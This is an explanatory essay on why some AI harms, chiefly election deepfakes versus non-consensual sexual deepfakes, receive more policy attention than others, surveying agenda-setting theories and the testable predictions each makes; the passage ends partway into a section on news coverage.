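# Why some AI harms get policy attention and others are neglected

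## What policy attention is and which harms are compared

Policy attention is the time, debate, lawmaking, enforcement and money that public bodies give to a problem. It is scarce because legislatures sit for a limited number of days and prosecutors' offices have limited staff, so work on one problem displaces work on another. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) is an early study of how issues come before a government.

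Artificial intelligence (AI) has added many problems to those competing for policy attention, including fraud with cloned voices, biased hiring software and forged images. Some people also fear that future systems could kill on a vast scale or escape human control. Governments and the press took up some of these harms quickly and passed over others that may be as common or as serious. Writers on the subject often contrast fake media about elections with fake sexual images of real people, both made with the same technology.

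### Deepfakes, in elections and in sexual abuse

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it seems to show a real person or event. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, and "fake". *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the user name of u/deepfakes, who opened a forum of the same name on the discussion site Reddit on 2 November 2017. Members made and shared software there that put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Samantha Cole, the reporter who published the first in-depth article on the videos that December, recalled in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) that forum users had built an easy-to-use program for this, FakeApp, by mid-January. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018.

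The sexual use therefore came first, and political examples followed within months. Understanding AI's *States are racing ahead of Congress to regulate deepfakes* cites a widely shared 2018 video in which a fake Barack Obama disparaged Donald Trump. That same year, Cole was already writing that the word "deepfake" had come to stand for the decay of truth.

An election deepfake is a deepfake about a candidate, an official or the voting process that circulates around an election. In the best-known American case, automated phone calls in January 2024 used a fake of President Biden's voice to urge registered Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. A sexual deepfake shows a real person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Williams (2024), in *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms*, reports that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an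 American advocacy group, advises lawmakers against using the word "deepfake", which perpetrators coined, and recommends "sexually explicit digital forgeries" instead.

Lawmakers define deepfakes differently, and the differences affect any count. Under the EU's AI Act, a "deep fake" can depict objects, places and events as well as people, provided that it would falsely appear authentic (European Commission, *Article 3*). Texas, which in 2019 became the first US state to restrict deepfakes in campaigns, covers only video, so its definition would exclude the fake Biden calls, which were audio only. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared the election laws of 18 states and found five different main terms for the forbidden material. Only three states used the word "deepfake", so a researcher who searches statute books for that word will miss most of the laws.

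The federal law on sexual deepfakes, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), uses the term "digital forgery" for an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly publish such an image online, with separate rules for adults and minors. If the image shows an adult, the prosecution must prove, among other things, that the person did not consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. If it shows a minor, the prosecution must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Statistics often merge the two groups. For example, the tally of states with sexual deepfake laws in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* (2026) includes both laws about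 sexual images of children and laws about images of adults.

The requirement of realism suits political deepfakes better than sexual ones. A fake speech by a candidate does harm by deceiving voters, so a clear label should remove much of the danger. But a sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that identifying such material as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm, and Williams points out that victims of crude or openly labelled fakes may have no remedy under laws that require realism.

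Some deepfakes belong to both kinds. Spreading a forged nude image of a candidate during a campaign abuses that person and may also affect the vote. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) describes such abuse as a particular risk for women who run for office, and *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* treats it as a threat to democratic participation. Anyone who sorts news stories or bills by kind needs a rule for these cases, and the choice of rule affects how much attention each kind is counted as getting.

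### Three agendas and five measures

An agenda is the short list of problems that people are taking seriously at a given time. The press, the public and officials each have one, and researchers study them separately. According to a review by Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), researchers usually measure the press's agenda by the amount and prominence of news coverage each issue gets, and the public's agenda by surveys asking which issues people think are important. The officials' agenda can be seen in things like hearings, bills and budgets.

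The three lists can differ widely. Newspapers may cover an issue heavily for a week without any committee taking it up, and legislators may pass a technical amendment that gets no press coverage. Public worry is also an unreliable measure of how many people have experienced a harm. In a UK survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), relatively few people reported having come across harmful deepfakes, but fear of them was high. Worry about an issue doesn't necessarily put it on the public agenda either, since a person can express concern about deepfakes when an interviewer raises them and still rank many other problems higher.

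Many ideas that reach officials' agenda never become policy, so Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats agenda setting and adoption as separate steps. Together, five measures track a problem through most of this process.

The first is news coverage. It records the attention of the press, which is not a public body, but it belongs here because many claims about neglected AI harms are claims about coverage. The usual tool is content analysis, in which researchers collect every article that meets a search rule and sort the articles by topic. Vogler and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Deepfakes*, did this for 380 articles that eleven Swiss online news outlets published between December 2017 and the end of 2023. Their categories included disinformation, crime, pornography and entertainment. "Disinformation" included fakes about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as well as those about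 politics, so it is broader than election deepfakes, and treating the two as the same would overstate the press's interest in elections.

Bills introduced are the earliest formal sign of lawmakers' interest. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) draws on 319 state bills proposed between 2019 and 2024. Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, and many bills go no further than their announcement. Enacted laws are a stricter measure, because a majority has to agree on the text. But an enacted law may still have no force. In August 2025, for example, a federal judge permanently blocked one of California's election deepfake laws on free-speech grounds.

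Enforcement covers investigations, prosecutions, fines and orders to remove material. A new law may go unenforced, and officials may act against a harm under older laws. Larkin calls the states' election deepfake laws "largely symbolic", having found no apparent prosecutions under them in the 2024 elections. Yet the man behind the fake Biden calls faced 26 criminal charges in New Hampshire, for offences such as voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission under its rules on calls. New Hampshire passed its own deepfake law only afterwards. A count of prosecutions under deepfake laws would miss this case, though it was probably the most forceful official response to any election deepfake in the country. For intimate images, the U.S. Congress gave platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request from the person shown,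 and made the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, responsible for enforcing this. How much attention this amounts to depends on how often the agency acts.

The last measure is how much public bodies spend on addressing a harm, including research, staff, police units and help for victims. This spending is hard to trace because few budgets have a line for a single AI harm, but it shows priorities that speeches and bills can hide.

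An invented example shows how much the five can differ. A country faces two AI harms: phone scams that use cloned voices, and fake videos of doctors recommending useless cures. A researcher records one year of attention to each harm.

| Measure | Voice scams | Fake doctor videos |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 900 | 300 |
| Bills introduced | 40 | 10 |
| Laws enacted | 2 | 6 |
| Prosecutions | 0 | 25 |
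| Public money | $1 million | $4 million |

The scams get three times as much news coverage as the doctor videos and four times as many bills. But they get a third as many laws, a quarter as much public money, and no prosecutions. Which harm seems to get more attention therefore depends on the measure. Averaging the five measures would not settle the question, because there is no natural way to convert news articles into prosecutions.

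### The common claim about deepfakes

The most common claim about the two kinds of deepfake is that election deepfakes drew far more attention than sexual ones, although most deepfakes online were sexual. Ajder and colleagues made an early version of this claim in their report. They classified 96 percent of the videos they found as pornographic and said that much of the media attention had gone to threats to democracy and to cyberattacks. The same year, the law professor Mary Anne Franks argued in Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) that bills aimed at political deepfakes would not protect the larger group at risk, women who appear in deepfake pornography without their consent. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* says that sexual images of women in public life have been largely overlooked despite "extensive media attention" to fakes that might disrupt elections.

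Ajder and colleagues wrote about the press in 2019, and Franks wrote about the bills of that summer. The later complaint is about debates on AI and democracy, where one would expect elections to dominate. None of these statements is evidence about laws enacted, prosecutions or budgets, and an accurate remark about 2019 may be false of 2026. By January 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 with laws on political ones, which is a reason for caution. The claim therefore has to be tested separately for each measure and period. Researchers can use an archive of articles to test whether election deepfakes led in news coverage between 2018 and 2023, but not whether society cares more about elections than about women.

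### What "neglected" can mean

A "neglected" harm may be one that receives little attention in absolute terms, with few articles, no bills and no budget. People can check this by counting, without agreeing on how bad the harm is. The word may also mean that a harm receives little attention relative to its size, which people can judge only by comparing the attention with an estimate of the harm.

The invented country shows why the two senses need separate treatment. Suppose that the voice scams hurt 1,000 people in the year and the doctor videos hurt 30,000. Public spending is then $1,000 per scam victim and about $133 per video victim. The videos receive four times as much money in total but less than a seventh as much per victim, so they are the better-funded harm in the absolute sense and the neglected one in the relative sense. This comparison counts every victim equally. If most scam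 victims lost their savings and most video victims lost only the price of a bottle of pills, the scams could be the neglected harm relative to the damage done. Proportional spending is also only a rough standard, because a harm that one cheap measure would stop does not need a budget that matches its size.

For deepfakes, the evidence is weakest on the amount of harm. The 96 percent figure is a share of videos and doesn't measure how many people were hurt or how badly. A private image sent round one school may do more damage than a celebrity video with a million views. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that understanding the effects of deepfakes on individuals will take more extensive research over a longer period. With election deepfakes, the main fear is a changed result or a loss of trust in voting. Either would affect millions of people, slightly or profoundly, but researchers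 can rarely trace such effects to one recording. Comparing these harms requires a common scale for injury to a person and injury to an institution, and people can reasonably disagree about that scale.

### Catastrophic risk as a hard case

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. Catastrophic risk is the hardest AI harm to compare with the others because most of the harm, if it comes, lies in the future. There are no victims to survey and no past cases to estimate a rate from.

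Judging whether a harm is neglected also requires an estimate of its risk. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill 100 million people gives an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is 10. Two analysts whose probabilities differ by this factor of ten thousand could agree on how many articles, bills and dollars are devoted to a harm and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is neglected. Estimating the severity of extinction also raises the moral question of whether the loss includes all the people who would otherwise have lived later.

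The measures of attention also work poorly for catastrophic AI risk. Prosecutors mostly act after an offence, so a shortage of prosecutions for AI catastrophe doesn't show how seriously a state takes the danger. Legal categories seldom match this risk either. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as something that has already led to a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or another listed harm. Its "systemic risk" category covers possible future harms, the "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that the most capable general-purpose AI models could spread at scale, but these include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole as well as threats to public safety. Counting rules on systemic risk would therefore overstate attention to catastrophic risk, because lawmakers meant those rules partly for other harms. If research on catastrophic risk can be separated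 from the rest of a government's AI safety spending, its funding is a somewhat more useful measure, since a government can fund research on a danger before it arrives.

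## Theories of how problems win or lose attention

Political scientists and sociologists were studying neglected problems long before deepfakes existed, mostly through American cases such as pollution, poverty, oil spills and nuclear power. Some of their theories concern why attention to a problem rises and falls when the problem has hardly changed. Others concern why officials take up one problem and leave another of similar size alone. Each theory also has testable implications for election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes.

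### Cycles and competition

The best-known account of the timing of attention is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). It argues that American attention to a domestic problem tends to follow a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest surges and then fades while the problem remains largely unsolved.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but not the public. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem, and they are confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third stage, they realise that a solution would take a great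 deal of money and require sacrifices by large groups that benefit from things as they are. Cars cause much of the smog, for example, but millions of drivers want to keep them.

Interest then declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored. By this time another problem is usually entering its own stage of discovery. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that governments created during the surge mostly survive, and Downs wrote that such a problem receives more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has never discovered.

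Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, and those that do tend to have three traits. First, the problem hurts a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, much more than it hurts most people. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem has no exciting qualities, or has lost them, as happened when riots disappeared from the nightly news.

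Sexual deepfakes have these traits to a fair degree. Most people will never appear in one, the image tools and lightly moderated platforms that make the abuse easy also provide many other people with entertainment or income, and the everyday abuse of unknown women seldom makes dramatic news. Downs's theory therefore implies that news coverage of sexual deepfakes will jump after a dramatic case and then fall, but stay above its earlier level. The theory is less useful for election deepfakes, because damage to an election affects all voters rather than a minority whom others can forget, and each new campaign can revive interest whether or not the fakes have become worse.

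Downs followed one problem at a time, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "arenas" such as newspapers, legislative committees, courts and charities. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity" because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings. Attention to a problem can grow quickly when one arena prompts activity in another, as when a news story leads to a hearing and the hearing leads to more news. The growth ends when the arenas run out of room, a rival problem displaces the first, or its promoters can no longer keep it dramatic.

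*The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* explains that, in this model, promoters have to present their claims dramatically and keep finding new links to current events, because audiences tire of a repeated message. Problems that suit political and economic interests also have an advantage in winning attention. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the resulting hierarchy. A few problems have "celebrity status". A larger number get some public attention, and professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them alive. Most problems stay at the margins.

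In this model, stories about sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes compete for coverage. An editor who has just run a story about one may not want a story about the other for a while, and an election gives reporters a drama whose date they know years ahead. Coverage of sexual deepfakes should therefore fall in the weeks before a national election, even if the abuse continues at the same rate. If coverage of both rose together, that would suggest that deepfake stories take space from other subjects rather than from each other.

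### Windows, bursts and sudden events

Heavy news coverage does not by itself produce a law. To find out what else is needed, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three "streams" of activity run through government more or less separately. Schiff (2023) summarizes them clearly in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*.

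In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should act on. A statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a focusing event can prompt this. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that makes the public and officials notice a problem at the same time. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals. The proposals that survive are usually workable, affordable and compatible with widely held values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes in who holds office.

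A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. These seldom coincide without help, and Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who spend effort and money to push a problem or a proposal onto the agenda. They often have a proposal long before anyone wants it, and wait for a problem to attach it to.

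Proposals on sexual deepfakes were closer to ready than those on election deepfakes. Many US states already had laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, which legislators could extend to forged ones, and few people openly oppose the principle of consent. Election deepfake laws, by contrast, restrict what people may publish about candidates, which is among the speech American courts protect most strongly. Kingdon's theory thus implies that after a scandal, legislatures will quickly pass sexual deepfake bills whose text largely existed beforehand, while election deepfake bills will stall more often or fail in court. Researchers can check this by comparing the text of each new law with earlier bills and older laws on intimate images.

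Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, were interested in much longer periods. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes policy as mostly stable, with occasional bursts of rapid change. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from biology. During the stable periods, a small circle of specialists controls policy on an issue and promotes a favourable image of it. These specialists may also present the issue as dull or technical so that outsiders leave it alone.

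Change begins when critics spread a different image of the issue or take it to a new venue, such as another committee, a court or a different level of government. Newcomers bring publicity, which attracts more newcomers, and the old arrangement can collapse within a few years. American nuclear power went through such a change as its public image turned from cheap, clean energy to danger. In later work, Baumgartner and Jones looked at yearly changes in US federal budget categories. They found a great many tiny changes, several very large ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would contain. If spending had moved in response to many small, independent pressures, the changes should have formed something close to a bell curve.

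For deepfakes, the theory implies that laws of both kinds will come in bursts, with hardly any for years and then many states passing them within one or two legislative sessions. A steady number each year would count against the theory. But a burst would be only weak support, since it could also happen because state legislatures copy one another's bills and many of them meet in the same months. The theory also doesn't predict which kind of deepfake states will legislate on first.

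Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the sudden events that other theories mention in passing, comparing hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater future harm. The harm is concentrated on a place or a community, and the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time. Such events had more effect on policy when an organised group was ready to use them. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for measures to prevent future damage. Fewer advocates pressed for prevention after hurricanes, and the debate was mostly about relief.

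Sexual deepfake abuse mostly happens out of sight. Many victims tell few people, and separate cases scattered across many towns are not an event in Birkland's sense. A fake of a famous singer can be an event, and so can the discovery that pupils at one school are victims. If Birkland is right, bills on sexual deepfakes will follow publicised cases rather than changes in the total number of victims, and bills on election deepfakes will follow a fake that disrupts a campaign. Laws passed before any such incident would be a problem for the theory, though a defender could answer that a harmless demonstration, such as the fake Obama video of 2018, had already suggested greater harm to come. But if demonstrations count as events, it is much harder to find a law that no event preceded.

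### Power to keep problems out

Theories of timing mostly start with problems that somebody has managed to raise in public, but some problems are kept from being raised. When Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz published *Two Faces of Power* in 1962, political scientists usually judged who held power by looking at who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz objected that a group also has power if it can shape values and procedures so that only issues harmless to it come up. They gave the example of a discontented university faculty member who resolves to attack a policy at the next meeting, then sits through it in silence, possibly for fear that others would treat the criticism as disloyalty. An observer who counted votes at the meeting would find no conflict.

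Some website owners, app stores and payment companies earn money from sexual deepfakes, and developers of general image tools want to release their products with few restrictions. A duty to block the abuse would cost these businesses money, while prison terms for individual users would cost them almost nothing. Bachrach and Baratz's argument therefore implies that early bills will punish the people who make or share the images and will not mention the companies. With election deepfakes, sitting legislators have power over the agenda, so one would expect them to leave their own campaigns' use of AI mostly unregulated.

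The argument is hard to test because a missing bill may only mean that nobody thought of it. Researchers would need some trace of the suppression, such as a draft clause dropped before publication or a legislator's explanation of why an idea was hopeless.

In *Political Organizations* (1973) and later works, James Q. Wilson analysed the power of interest groups by looking at how each policy's costs and benefits are distributed. People organise when each of them has a lot at stake. A farm subsidy gives large benefits to a few people and spreads the cost thinly, so those few lobby for it and hardly anyone resists. Wilson called this client politics. A pollution rule helps everyone a little and costs a few factories a lot. The factories fight it while the public barely notices, so passing it takes a skilled policy entrepreneur and often a scandal. When a policy would help one small group a lot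 and hurt another a lot, the two groups lobby against each other. When both costs and benefits are spread widely, the outcome depends mainly on majority opinion.

Wilson's theory implies that how easily a deepfake law passes depends as much on its design as on its subject. Legislatures should be able to criminalize posting sexual deepfakes without much opposition, because the people who post them have no lobby. Duties on platforms would face resistance from a few wealthy companies, while the benefits would be spread over everyone who might someday become a victim. The theory therefore predicts that these duties will pass later than criminal penalties, usually after a scandal and visible lobbying. It also predicts that election deepfake laws will need less outside pressure, because they benefit candidates, who have a great deal at stake and many of whom already sit in the legislature.

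Advocacy groups also influence which problems get attention. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), a study of international campaigns on war and human rights, the political scientist Charli Carpenter calls large, well-connected organisations such as Human Rights Watch gatekeepers. A small group with a new concern usually takes it to one of them. If the gatekeeper adopts the issue, other organisations tend to follow, and if it declines, the issue may stall. Gatekeepers' reasons for refusing often have little to do with how severe the problem is. The issue may fall outside their mandate, seem to belong to another group, or threaten relations with their partners. One of Carpenter's cases was the effort to ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, which grew into an international campaign after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012.

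Election deepfakes fit the mandates of existing groups that work on voting and campaign finance. Sexual deepfakes concern women's organisations, child protection charities and digital rights groups, but don't clearly belong to any one of them, and digital rights groups may worry that rules on removing images will also suppress lawful speech. Carpenter's account therefore suggests that election deepfakes found established advocates sooner. It also suggests that bills on sexual deepfakes should become common only after large organisations adopt the issue, which can be tested by comparing the dates of adoption with the dates of the bills.

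### Blame, sympathy and usable solutions

To win allies, advocates have to explain who or what caused the harm. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that a bad condition becomes a public problem when people come to see it as the result of human action rather than fate. She sorted causal stories into four kinds, by whether the action was purposeful and whether its consequences were intended. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives a hurricane as an example of an accidental cause, for which nobody is to blame, and a company that knowingly pollutes to increase its profits as an example of an intentional one. A cause is inadvertent if people act on purpose but do not foresee or intend the harm, and mechanical if a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out somebody else's design.

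Advocates have a reason to describe a harm as intentional, because this identifies someone to punish. The accused describe it as an accident or an unforeseen side effect. Explanations with many interacting causes compete poorly, even when accurate, because they leave officials with nobody in particular to act against.

Someone who forges a nude image of a classmate or a recording of a candidate has acted on purpose, so both kinds of deepfake fit a story of intent. Both should therefore attract more attention than biased hiring software, whose cause may be old data that nobody chose with bad motives. Within each kind, a case with a known culprit should lead to more bills than an equally harmful case whose culprit is anonymous. The company that made the tool will tell a story of inadvertence, in which it built a general product and others abused it.

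The victims' public image matters as well as the culprit's. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argued that officials treat groups according to how much power they have and how well the public thinks of them. They called a group's popular image its "social construction" and regarded it as a stereotype that politics, the media, history and religion help create. They combined power and image to define four types of group.

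| | Positive image | Negative image |
|---|---|---|
| **More power** | Advantaged: the elderly, business, veterans, scientists | Contenders: the rich, big unions, cultural elites |
| **Less power** | Dependents: children, mothers, disabled people | Deviants: criminals, drug addicts, gangs |

Schneider and Ingram assumed that elected officials want both to be re-elected and to solve recognised problems. Giving benefits to an advantaged group is attractive because the group is grateful and other people think it deserves the help. Punishing deviants is almost as attractive because they cannot retaliate at the polls and the public approves. Officials therefore tend to give advantaged groups more help, and deviants more punishment, than an effective policy would require. For contenders, officials prefer benefits that few outsiders notice and burdens that sound heavier than they are.

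Dependents, such as children and mothers, get sympathy but little money because they have too little power to compete for resources. Officials still want to look as if they are on these groups' side. According to Schneider and Ingram, the usual result is symbolic policy, and the practical work tends to fall to lower levels of government or the private sector.

The theory predicts fast action to protect children only when that action is punishing offenders. When someone makes a sexual deepfake of a child, the public sympathises with the child and not the offender, so the theory predicts that criminal penalties will pass quickly. Counselling, specialist police and help with removing images cost money, so it predicts that they will come slowly, if at all.

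Adult women who appear in deepfake pornography are harder to place in the table. Some people see them as victims of abuse, while others blame them for posting photographs or dismiss the fakes as something famous people should expect. Performers whose bodies appear under other women's faces may get even less sympathy. Schneider and Ingram also thought that women as a group were gaining power and losing some of their positive image as they organised. The theory therefore implies that policymakers will act more slowly for adult women than for children, at least until the victims' image changes. Schneider and Ingram described, for example, how some people viewed AIDS patients as little better than criminals until the public learned that children, haemophiliacs and the basketball player Magic Johnson had also been infected. Cases involving schoolgirls and admired celebrities could change the image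 of deepfake victims in a similar way.

Offenders may also be hard to classify. *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* (2020) applies all four types to young people, who do not always count as dependents. When a teenage boy makes a nude image of a classmate, legislators have to decide whether he is a criminal or a child in need of correction, so the expected rush to punish is less certain. The theory explains election deepfakes least well. Candidates have power, but the deceived voters are probably too broad a group to have an image, as Schneider and Ingram observed of motorists.

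Schneider and Ingram's theory corrects Wilson's on one point. Welfare payments go to a limited group while taxpayers share the cost, so by Wilson's reasoning the payments should be hard to cut. But several American states cut them in the 1980s and early 1990s. Schneider and Ingram argue that this happened because many voters had come to see the poor as lazy.

Even a group with a good image can wait decades for effective help. *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives* (Shiffman and Smith, *The Lancet*, 2007) examines the international campaign to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, which began in 1987. Twenty years later, more than 500,000 women were still dying each year, and the issue had much less political priority than some other health problems. Shiffman and Smith define political priority as leaders expressing sustained concern, adopting policies and providing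 resources in proportion to the problem.

They grouped the influences on priority under four headings. The first is the strength of the people involved, including whether they are united and have respected leaders. The second is ideas, meaning whether advocates agree on the problem and its solution, and whether they can present it in a way that moves outsiders. The third is political context, which includes Kingdon's windows. The fourth is the nature of the issue, meaning whether there are credible measurements, how severe the harm is, and whether effective and affordable remedies exist. The maternal health campaign was weak under several of these headings. Its members had long disagreed about whether to train traditional birth attendants or provide emergency care, and deaths were hard to count in countries with poor records.

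Sexual deepfakes do well by these criteria. Victims can show the image that harmed them, most advocates want platforms to remove it and courts to punish the person responsible, and Ajder and colleagues' 96 percent figure is easy to quote. Election deepfakes have no accepted measure of damage, and reformers disagree about whether to ban them, label them or rely on rebuttal. Shiffman and Smith's framework therefore implies that sexual deepfakes will eventually lead to more laws, enforcement and public spending, even if election deepfakes get more news coverage.

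### Where the predictions conflict

Many of these predictions overlap, and those that differ are more useful for comparing the theories. Downs, Kingdon and Birkland would all expect activity to increase after a shocking case, so an increase does little to show which of them is right.

Schneider and Ingram's theory implies that legislatures will protect children from sexual deepfakes first and adult women later. Kingdon's suggests a short gap or none, because the proposal for adults was an easy extension of existing law. Researchers can measure the gap in each state, but they need to account for older laws. If a state's ban on sexual images of children already covered forged ones, its legislators may have passed a deepfake law for adults first because children had less need of a new law.

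If Birkland is right that focusing events drive legislation, election deepfake laws should be rare until a fake does visible damage. On Wilson's theory, candidates have reason to legislate before anyone is hurt, because they would be protecting themselves.

Wilson's theory and Bachrach and Baratz's both suggest that technology companies will avoid burdens for some time. In Wilson's account, companies openly lobby against bills that have been introduced, whereas in Bachrach and Baratz's, potential sponsors never introduce the bills because they expect to lose. A long list of defeated proposals for platform duties would favour Wilson's account.

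The theories also give different reasons for a decline in coverage. Downs argues that the public loses interest as it learns the drawbacks of a solution, so coverage of deepfakes should weaken after people start to argue about censorship, privacy or the burden on platforms. In Hilgartner and Bosk's theory, a newer problem can displace deepfakes even if nobody has discussed those drawbacks.

### Explaining after the fact

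The main objection to these theories is that they explain outcomes more easily than they predict them, because they can fit both success and failure. After a law passes, an analyst can nearly always find a policy window, a policy entrepreneur, a villain and an alarming event. If the bill fails, the analyst can say that the streams did not meet or that the event was not dramatic enough.

Downs described the issue-attention cycle loosely. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he said it affects "most key domestic problems" and also that not all major social problems go through it. He also did not make clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because a surge of attention that has already produced an agency has a more lasting effect than one that produced only discussion.

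Schneider and Ingram's theory drew a related complaint from the political scientist Robert Lieberman, who debated them in *Social Construction (Continued)*. He called their treatment of policy and social construction "circular". If officials punish a group because its image is bad, and the punishment is part of the evidence for the bad image, the theory cannot be disproved. Ingram and Schneider answered that they wanted to understand how images shape policy and how policy then affects the way citizens see themselves and take part in politics. It is reasonable to propose influence in both directions, but to test it a researcher has to measure a group's image before the policy changes.

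The original article said that images could be measured through speeches, news coverage, interviews and surveys, but conceded that nobody had yet studied how elected officials see the groups in the table. Nearly 25 years later, Kreitzer and Smith, in *Reproducible and Replicable*, found that there was still no systematic sorting of politically important groups into the four types, and set out to provide one. Scholars had used the theory heavily in the meantime. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, counted 111 empirical applications between 1993 and 2013. That count is better evidence that the theory is useful than that it predicts well, because researchers can choose cases that fit it.

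A better reply to the objection is to derive falsifiable predictions from a theory and test them against records collected for other purposes. Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's theory this way. They coded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak, but at different times. Public works had 53 percent of its activity in the 1930s, and the environment had 67 percent in the 1970s. The peaks came during or just after the periods of greatest public concern, as one would expect if attention drives organisational change.

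They also tested Downs's claim that a problem never sinks back to its old level. They reported that activity in five areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. But by their own table, one of the five, education, peaked in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so it had no later decade to compare. They also did not list housing, which peaked in the 1940s and had about the same share of its activity per decade before and after. The evidence for cycles is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting gain.

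Other theories partly avoid the objection because of how they are framed. Birkland defined focusing events by features that an observer can record on the day, so an event can meet the definition without affecting policy. Baumgartner and Jones made claims about the overall pattern of change across many issues. Statistical evidence can contradict those claims, even though the theory cannot predict which issue will have the next burst of change.

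Anyone who applies these theories to deepfakes in 2026 already knows some of the results, such as that more US states have laws on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. A theory therefore deserves little credit for matching that difference. Better tests use details that the state counts don't show, such as the order of events, the text of the bills, who lobbied and where the money went. The predictions below focus on those details where possible.

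| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs: issue-attention cycle | Coverage of sexual deepfakes jumps after a dramatic case, then settles above its old level | Coverage stays at its peak for years, or returns to its old level |
| Hilgartner and Bosk: competition for limited room | Stories about sexual deepfakes become fewer just before national elections | Coverage of both kinds rises together |
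| Kingdon: policy windows | After a scandal, sexual deepfake bills based on existing text pass quickly, while election bills stall or fail in court more often | Most of the new laws have no earlier model, or election laws pass and survive just as easily |
| Baumgartner and Jones: punctuated equilibrium | Laws of both kinds arrive in bursts after years with very few | States pass a steady number each year |
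| Birkland: focusing events | Bills of each kind follow publicised incidents, not the number of victims | Many laws pass before any notable incident |
| Bachrach and Baratz: issues kept off the agenda | Early bills on sexual deepfakes punish individuals and do not mention companies; election bills barely touch legislators' own campaigns | Early bills often include duties for companies or strict limits on candidates |
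| Wilson: concentrated and diffuse costs | Criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes pass before platform duties, which companies openly oppose; election laws need little outside pressure | Platform duties pass as early as penalties, or election laws pass only after long outside campaigns |
| Carpenter: gatekeepers | Election deepfakes find established advocates first, and sexual deepfake bills multiply after large organisations adopt the issue | Sexual deepfake bills multiply without support from large organisations |
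| Stone: causal stories | For both kinds, cases with a known culprit lead to more bills than equally harmful anonymous ones | Anonymous cases lead to as many bills |
| Schneider and Ingram: power and public image | Penalties for sexual deepfakes of children come before those for adults, and victims of either age get little public money | Laws for adults come first where neither group had protection, or help for victims gets substantial funds |
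| Shiffman and Smith: political priority | Sexual deepfakes end up with more laws, enforcement and money than election deepfakes, whatever their share of the news | Election deepfakes receive more enforcement and money |

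## News coverage of deepfakes compared with the harm they do

The claim that election deepfakes drew far more attention than sexual ones began as a claim about the press, so news coverage is the natural place to start testing it. The most useful count is the Swiss one by Vogler and Rauchfleisch, who found their 380 articles by searching news sites for the word "deepfake" in its various spellings. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of articles:

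| Main topic | December 2017 to 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
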